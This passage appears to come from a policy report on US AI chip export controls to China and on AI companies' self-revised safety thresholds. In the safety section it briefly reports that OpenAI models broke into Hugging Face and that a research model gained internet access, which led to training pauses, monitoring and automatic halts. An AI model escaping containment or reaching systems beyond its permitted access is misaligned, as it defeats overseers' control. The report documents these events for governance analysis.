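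In August Trump disclosed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%, and he described the H20 as obsolete. The deal was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not issued a regulation to put the deal into effect. The payments also did nothing for security, because they do not change what the chips can do in a Chinese data centre.

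In any case, later H20 sales brought in very little revenue. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged back doors in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the licence requirement took effect.

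### The B30A and the trade truce

Nvidia next proposed the B30A, a China-only chip from its newest generation, Blackwell, with half the computing speed of the full B300. Its total processing performance (TPP) would have been about 30,000, more than 12 times the H20's and more than six times the highest limit in the 2023 rule. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the rules, but it could sell the B30A only if the government changed its policy.

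Trump seemed open to the idea in August, when he said he might allow a Blackwell chip with 30% to 50% less performance. Before meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October, he suggested that they would discuss Blackwell, but he said afterwards that they had not. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other senior officials had reportedly advised against a sale, and in early November the White House said it would not allow one.

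The same meeting did produce a concession on another part of the export controls, the Entity List, which names organisations that need a US licence to receive American technology. On 29 September, BIS had extended the licence requirement to any company at least half owned by listed organisations, to stop them buying through unlisted subsidiaries. China objected strongly, and in October it announced sweeping new controls on rare earths. After the summit, both governments suspended their new rules for a year.

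The affiliates rule was meant to stop listed companies from evading existing limits, and it set no performance limit of its own. Nobody claimed in November that the evasion had stopped. American companies had complained about the cost of checking who owned their customers, but the rare-earth controls made suspension urgent. Companies had supplied most of the pressure to loosen the older computer controls, and much of the evidence, whereas this time a foreign government affected by the rule controlled rare earths that the United States needed.

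### The H200 announcement

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. Blackwell chips and the generation after them remained off limits. Huang had lobbied for months, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,840, but it has more memory and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second instead of 3.35. It has neither the H20's slow processor nor the H800's slow links.

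Trump said the sales would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. He also complained that President Biden had forced companies to spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted, though Chinese companies had ordered H20s in large numbers. Building deliberately weaker chips does waste money, but if companies keep designing them to fit a limit, a government can also respond by measuring the danger better.

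The refusal of the B30A a month earlier may have helped the H200, because the older chip looked like a compromise next to a Blackwell chip even though it far exceeded the 2023 limits.

The 25% payment eventually became a tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the government charged the tariff when the chips entered the United States on their way to China, as Reuters explains. This avoided the constitutional problem because Congress may tax imports.

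### A limit drawn around two chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets out the terms. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and the exporter meets a list of conditions. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications for chips at or above either limit.

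| | H200 | AMD MI325X | B30A | January 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | about 20,800 | about 30,000 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.8 | 6.0 | about 4.0 | below 6.5 |

The H200 would have fitted under much lower limits, such as a TPP of 16,000 and a bandwidth of 5 TB/s. The limits were more likely set to fit the MI325X, AMD's rival to the H200, which comes within about 1% of the TPP limit and 8% of the bandwidth limit. BIS names both chips as examples in the rule. It had set limits just below the A100's figures in 2022 and 2023 to catch that chip, and in 2026 it again set limits around specific chips, this time to let the H200 and MI325X through.

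Treating AMD and Nvidia alike is fair to the companies but unrelated to what makes a chip dangerous. BIS offers no evidence that a chip with a TPP of 22,000 would give China something that one with 20,800 would not. Export-control law allowed BIS to issue the rule without seeking public comment, so outside experts had no formal chance to question the figures beforehand.

People measure the increase from two different limits in the 2023 rule, a general limit of 4,800 TPP and a limit of 1,600 for chips with a high performance density, such as the H200. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the general limit and 9.9 times the lower one. The new ceiling is 4.4 times the general limit and 13 times the lower one. For chips like the H200, the comparison with the lower limit is the better guide to what changed.

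The rule also sets a numerical limit on memory bandwidth, which IFP, the Washington think tank, had wanted in 2025 to tighten the controls. The limit covers traffic between a chip and all of its working memory, wherever the memory sits, unless that traffic already counts toward the chip's links to other devices. A designer therefore can't avoid the limit by moving memory to a separate package. Exporters must also report the speed of the chip's links to other devices, but the rule doesn't limit it.

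### Why a China-only chip gets no quota

The most original condition is a cap on volume. For each chip, an exporter must show that the computing power it ships to China and Macau will be no more than half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. If it designed a new chip for China alone, it could not send any there, because the chip would have no American sales.

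Tying exports to US sales deals with the H20 problem better than any earlier limit. A company can still build a chip with a TPP of 20,900 and improve whatever BIS does not limit, such as the links between chips. But to send 200,000 of them to China, it first has to sell 400,000 in the United States, where customers can buy Blackwell chips instead, so it would probably have to cut the price a great deal. BIS also asks exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch, which makes it harder to alter an old product quietly and keep its sales record.

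The rule's summary limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule, but the list of things an exporter must certify does not include that date. A lawyer for a company with a newer chip might argue that sales to Americans are enough for it to qualify.

The cap is less restrictive than it sounds. It applies to each model separately, so the older H100, which also falls below both limits, would have its own quota. The cap is also based on all sales since launch, so an established product starts with a large allowance. That allowance stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips, which would give Nvidia a new reason to ask for a higher limit.

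To protect American buyers, exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for the United States. The capacity promise is hard to check because the H200 and Blackwell come from closely related TSMC production lines. While American customers are waiting for Blackwell, almost any new H200 made for China could count as a diversion of capacity.

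Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test a sample and confirm that its speed, memory and links match the exporter's description. The laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. Regulators have no comparable check for training compute. The testing also helps the government collect the tariff, because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States to be tested. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China directly from outside the United States.

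BIS relies largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter to learn who will use a chip, since laboratory tests can't show this. The buyer has to describe how it screens customers and list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. A cloud company must also promise not to pass on models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. This condition would be awkward for the many Chinese developers who publish their models for anyone to download.

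### What Chinese companies asked for and received

BIS published little about the licences, but in November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed of its kind under the current export-control law. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs across 21 applications, in which Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

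BIS thus approved about a quarter of what the companies requested. But even if every approved chip were an H200, the slower of the two, together they would match the computing speed of about 880,000 H100s. The 1.3 million H20s that alarmed IFP in 2025 would match about 194,000 H100s.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has listed all four as having ties to the Chinese military. The January rule forbids sales to military users, but being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically make a company a military user under the export regulations. BIS could therefore approve these sales without breaking its own rule. The chips could still be used for military work, since a cloud company can rent the same chip to a shop and later to a weapons laboratory.

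Approval also doesn't guarantee a sale. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips. The tariff on them would be at most $600 million.

Beijing was again the main obstacle. Its officials wanted to reduce China's reliance on American technology and withheld approval for large-scale imports. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion. Nvidia may have sold many of them in other quarters or not yet recorded the revenue,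 or the two people may have been wrong.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She gave no reason, and Reuters could not establish whether the halt was permanent. The halt does not affect chips that have already left the United States, so any waiting in Hong Kong could still enter mainland China if Beijing began allowing them in.

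At the start of December, the January rule was still in force. A company could apply to sell the H200 to China, although Nvidia had stopped deliveries and China was limiting purchases.

### The arguments for and against selling

The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the January rule by citing "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It says the rule's conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding American capabilities or supply. In 2022, its aim was to prevent military uses and surveillance.

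The rule fits the newer aim fairly well. American companies should stay ahead if China may have at most half as many of each older chip as the United States, which also has the newer ones. But a lead does not prevent the uses that worried BIS in 2022. An army can have enough computing power to design a weapon even if its rival has twice as much. BIS kept a condition against military use and never openly dropped the original purpose. It should have explained why that condition would now be enough, when in 2022 it thought it had to withhold the chips themselves.

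Nvidia argues that staying out of China gives the market to Huawei, which can use the revenue to build better chips and attract developers to its software. In 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. In April 2026 he told an interviewer that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

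Selling American chips to China would probably slow Huawei if Beijing let Chinese companies choose their suppliers, but it discouraged purchases of the H20 and then held back imports of the H200. This suggests that the Chinese government intends to develop a domestic industry whatever Washington allows. If so, American sales fill a shortage while Huawei catches up, and do much less to keep Chinese companies dependent. Nvidia can reply that Beijing learned from several years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. That may well be true, but lifting the restrictions would not necessarily make Beijing willing to rely on them again.

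IFP opposed the H200 decision because no Chinese chip came close to the H200's performance. It noted in December 2025 that Huawei had no plans for a chip to match the H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that month, estimated that Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap would widen to 17 times by 2027. He also expected Huawei's total output of computing power to remain a few per cent of Nvidia's. After BIS published the January rule, he called the policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable.

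The licence records support IFP and McGuire on supply. Companies that could buy an equally good chip at home would be unlikely to want 3.4 million American ones, even if the applications were somewhat inflated. The argument that a foreign rival would make the sale anyway was therefore weak in January 2026, as it had been for the fast computers of the 1990s. McGuire's complaint about enforcement is also persuasive where BIS depends on Chinese buyers' descriptions of their own customers. It applies less to the cap and the laboratory tests, which use information from inside the United States.

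Nvidia has a better case on quantity. It describes its shipments as limited, legal and authorised, and the review took more than half a year. A few tens of thousands of chips for each large company would not transform Chinese AI. But BIS approved far more than that, and much of the restraint on shipments came from Beijing.

### Megaspeed and the November 2026 rule

Megaspeed International is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, including to customers in China. American investigators suspect it of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. In *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, Rogelberg (2026) cites a report that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips there over two years.

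The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. But Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, and in June 2026 Lutnick also held off adding more than 100 other firms.

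The matter became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, whom US intelligence agencies reportedly suspected of spying for China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had all wanted to list Megaspeed for months, but "Commerce has the pen". According to Axios, Bessent had already confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). Sources also told Axios that Trump had approved curbs on chip sales three times while Lutnick stalled (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*).

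Lutnick had reportedly argued that tougher controls would escalate the trade war. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed for that reason, to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. If so, the 2025 truce was still holding back enforcement a year later, in a case unrelated to the rules the two governments had agreed to suspend.

On 16 November BIS issued a rule, effective immediately, that restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in other countries and added licensing requirements for sales to five countries where it saw a high risk of diversion. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres abroad, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

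Congress had been pressing for similar measures. The House had already passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access, and senators had proposed reviewing licences themselves and tracking chips after sale. After the scandal, Republicans joined Democrats in criticising Lutnick, who agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. Mast released the licence records three days after the rule, so their release cannot have prompted the rule, but it made it harder to return to approving licences quietly.

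The scandal probably explains the timing of the rule better than its substance. BIS could hardly have thought up a detailed rule on remote access in the few days after Huang resigned, and the weakness it addressed was already familiar. Before November, the companies and officials who wanted good relations with China had strong reasons to resist a new rule, and few voters had heard of Megaspeed. Once the story was on television, waiting became politically riskier because it looked like protecting a company under investigation.

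On 23 November Commerce finally moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that this came hours after Nvidia's board brought Huang back as chief executive. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not allege that any occurred. Commerce chairs the committee of several departments that formally makes these decisions, which helps explain how it could hold up a listing that others supported. The listing came late for Nvidia's own sales, since the company had stopped supplying Megaspeed 17 months earlier.

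### A ratchet or a swing

In early 2023, the fastest data-centre chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China was the H800, with a TPP of 15,840. After October 2023, the fastest had a TPP of about 2,370, and in April 2025 the government blocked that chip too. Since January 2026, Nvidia has been able to sell the H200 to China with a licence. Its TPP is also 15,840, so on this measure the policy is back where it was in early 2023, though the H200 has better memory and links than the H800.

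Whether the limit appears to ratchet upward depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from April 2025, it rose twice within a year, from below the H20 to the H20 and then to the H200. Two increases are too few to establish a pattern, and between them the White House turned down the B30A. If each concession had simply made the next one easier, the B30A should have had a better chance after the return of the H20.

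The answer also depends on whether the limit exists to preserve an American lead or to deny China certain abilities. In early 2023 the H800 matched the computing speed of the H100, then Nvidia's best chip. In 2026 the H200 has about a quarter of the speed of the B300. China's access is therefore much tighter relative to the frontier than it was in early 2023. But it is looser in absolute terms, because a given number of chips can do more, and better training methods have also expanded what Chinese developers can do with each chip.

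The November rule tightened the restrictions on renting chips abroad but kept the higher January limits on buying them. On 20 November Bessent, who had pushed for action against Megaspeed, said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions. Policy as a whole has both loosened and tightened, but the government has not lowered the limit on direct sales since July 2025.

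"Swing" is the better description of the record so far. BIS blocked the H20 by letter, dropped the Diffusion Rule by announcement and raised the limit on chips without public comment. It used the same freedom to close the remote-access gap within days once the politics changed. This is not especially reassuring, because a limit that officials can move this easily will tend to follow whichever pressure is strongest at the time. In these two years, that pressure came at different times from Nvidia, China's rare earths and a scandal.

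## Safety thresholds that AI companies set and revise themselves

The leading AI companies also publish frameworks that limit how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protection. Each company writes its own limits, tests its own models against them and can amend them.

### How a company framework works

A safety framework pairs dangerous capabilities with safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons. Models that reach it get protections called ASL-3, which include filters that block dangerous requests, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for model weights.

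OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

These thresholds describe what a model can do, so they still apply to a dangerous model when better training methods bring the compute used to train it below a fixed limit. But judging whether a model has crossed one of these thresholds is much harder than adding up the operations used to train it.

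In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a policy setting its own safety thresholds, and OpenAI followed that December. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with the evaluator METR, explains that one goal was to make companies work on safety more urgently. A company has a strong reason to prepare protections if it has said that training a model with certain abilities isn't safe without them.

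California and the EU now require large developers to have safety frameworks, but both companies address those laws in documents separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach and may define catastrophic risk differently. The companies therefore remain largely free to change the voluntary documents.

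### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally".

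Anthropic's list for itself and its list for the industry differ most on models that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Its list for itself includes carrying out ambitious research projects on security, logging all critical AI development work and testing its models' behaviour systematically. Anthropic could complete every item on that list and still not meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

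The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to make a written case showing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, which served much of the same purpose.

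An earlier revision is harder to defend. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but employees are an obvious route for stealing a model, and eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet the standard.

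Other changes came after a company found that a rule didn't work. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. It also admitted that its methods could not reliably establish a safety margin that its first policy had required. Some revisions added thresholds, including one in March 2025 for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.

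### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

Under its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after safeguards. It could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. In April 2025 it replaced the scores with a promise to minimise risks sufficiently. This changed less than it might seem, since the old scores also took safeguards into account, but the old version specified how much risk could remain. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, found it very unclear how much assurance would suffice. The High threshold for cybersecurity requires that a model can automate hackers' work, and the critique pointed out that a model might greatly help human hackers long before it could do that.

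In February 2025, before it published the new framework, OpenAI said that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats, a capability that would count as High. It released its o3 model the day after it published the framework.

The April version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

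The reasoning resembles the foreign-supply argument for loosening export controls and has the same weakness. It makes some sense for a weapon recipe that a rival's model already provides, but not for a model that might escape its developer's control.

The clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Suppose five developers have safeguards worth 100 on some scale and a sixth releases a model with safeguards worth 40. If all five have the same clause, each could argue for lowering its safeguards to 41, and each reduction would make the next look less important. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition.

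Anthropic's 2026 policy also makes some commitments depend on competitors, but in the opposite direction. It commits the company to following the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. This gives rivals a reason to raise their standards, but has no effect if they don't.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase.

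Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy did not make clear what had to double for the threshold to be met. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, specified progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the reading it chose makes the threshold harder to reach, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power.

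The policy illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9² = 81). The baseline is progress made without significant help from AI, so it doesn't rise as AI speeds up the research.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. In the policy's example, that would be a gain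 of about 76 (9^1.97), below the 81 (9^2) needed.

Brinsa reports that METR suggested describing the speed-up as about 2, rather than below 2, would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

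On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. In the policy's example, 1.1 times would mean an 11-fold gain in a year, and 2.9 times a 585-fold gain. That range is too wide to show which side of the threshold Anthropic is on, so the result depends on who interprets the data.

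Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that soon afterwards, on 10 November, the company filed an amendment saying that it had met the threshold. Anthropic said this was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies when the company observes or expects a doubling. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold itself, though it called that assessment uncertain.

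Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast, rather than waiting until the evidence was undeniable. But this also meant that it didn't have to say whether it should have made the declaration in the summer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. The setting may also have encouraged candour, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus faces legal liability that a voluntary safety policy doesn't create.

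Meeting the threshold called for Anthropic's own list of measures and for outside review of its risk reports. It did not oblige the company to stop training or releasing models.

### Precautions and pauses

The companies have also applied safeguards before they were sure that a model needed them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice make a weapon. Bloomberg Government reported that by December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk and was adding defences against hacking.

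OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its coming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. Before the break-in, it had not monitored every training run in which models used tools.

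OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. OpenAI's framework permitted this if the safeguards were good enough, and the company again judged that itself. It was also unclear who inside the company was making such assessments. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the responsible team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

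A second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases, and OpenAI described matching their rigour as a goal.

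The rules OpenAI adopted afterwards are stricter than its earlier practice. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which a central system carries out within 35 seconds.

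Anthropic also showed some restraint. In August it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and said it did not plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

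These pauses are evidence against a steady loosening of the rules, since delays cost a company money and may let a rival get ahead. But OpenAI's two pauses came after its containment had failed. Pausing general release also doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally, where it can help build its successor.

### Who decides that a threshold was wrong

The companies' best argument for revising their frameworks is that the early thresholds were guesses, and that keeping a rule after learning it measures the wrong thing would make nobody safer. In 2023 nobody knew which tests would reveal a dangerous model or which safeguards would work. Anthropic still says that it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and in February 2026 it admitted that its assessments had become "more subjective than we would like".

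Critics reply that the company that gains from a looser threshold also decides when the original guess was wrong. Alder, in the invented country, had to persuade a ministry, whereas an AI company that sets its own thresholds can approve the change itself.

Revising its own safety thresholds can weaken a company's policy even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose that a framework has ten rules that are too strict and ten that are too lax. An overly strict rule delays a product, so staff notice it quickly and might fix eight of the ten. An overly lax rule causes no trouble until something goes wrong, so they might fix only two. Every change would be justified, but the framework would be looser overall. NASA's reviewers also had a reason for each departure they accepted from the shuttle's original design.

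Anthropic's second argument is that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its chance to do safety research. That could well happen, but Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up a firm commitment because of a prediction about its rivals. The old policy aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, while the new one gives priority to the total risk from all developers. Anthropic explained these changes openly, which is better than leaving the old promise in place and reinterpreting it.

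GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research group, took a similar view. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that the company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A framework that a company can amend depends on the company's willingness to follow it, and Amodei himself writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a worrying model.

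### What outside assessors can check

Outside review has become much more thorough in 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, worked mainly from the company's written case. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the kind of survey the section used is hard to calibrate. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it removed nothing from the review.

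METR went deeper in its study of accelerated research. Over 11 weeks, it examined test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. This let it compare the public report with the private one. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers can't check that material.

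Both companies have since let assessors work inside them. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each group's work. The four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

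These assessors can find out whether a company's public claims match its internal data and whether it is applying the safeguards it describes. Unlike bank examiners, they are not backed by a regulator that can order changes. Since April, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewer, but the trust had not requested one by the time of the August report, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

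Neither company needs outside approval to change its thresholds. California comes closest to requiring it. A large developer that materially changes the framework it maintains under state law must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it can make the change without outside approval.

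## Drafting rules that are hard to evade

Anyone who knows the exact number in a law can design a product around it. Drafters of tax, drug, banking and arms-control laws met this problem long before AI. They responded with anti-evasion clauses, which cover conduct arranged to escape a rule while defeating its purpose. Some require proof of a person's motive, while others depend only on how transactions are connected or what a product can do.

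### Asking what an arrangement was for

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule in their tax law, which lets officials cancel the benefit of a scheme that complies with every specific provision. Britain's rule, passed in 2013, applies only if gaining a tax advantage was "the main purpose, or one of the main purposes" of the arrangement and the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Before using the rule, tax officials must consult an independent panel, whose published opinions have mostly gone against the taxpayer.

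The second condition keeps the rule from punishing ordinary compliance. The toymaker that cut a toy's lead content to just under the legal limit may have cared only about the limit, but it still did what lawmakers wanted.

Canada's Supreme Court decided an almost perfect case of threshold gaming in *Deans Knight* (2023). A company had about C$90 million of unused tax losses and other deductions, and it would lose most of them if anyone acquired control of it. Control generally meant a majority of the votes. An investor bought debt convertible into 35% of the voting shares and all of the non-voting shares, and a contract gave the investor power over the company's main decisions. The court held that this was equivalent to control and defeated the restriction's purpose, so the company could not use the deductions.

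By then the Canadian government had won four of the six cases on its anti-avoidance rule that reached the Supreme Court. But the final ruling in *Deans Knight* came 15 years after the 2008 investment at issue. A tax authority can wait that long because it can still collect the money with interest. A regulator that won its case 15 years after someone trained a dangerous model would gain very little.

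US export regulations already contain a purpose clause, which forbids any action taken "with intent to evade" them. BIS did not use it against the A800 or the H20, though Nvidia openly designed both chips around the limits. This is understandable, because the clause suits cases where someone disguises a forbidden sale, and applying it to a chip that was plainly outside the controls would be a considerable stretch.

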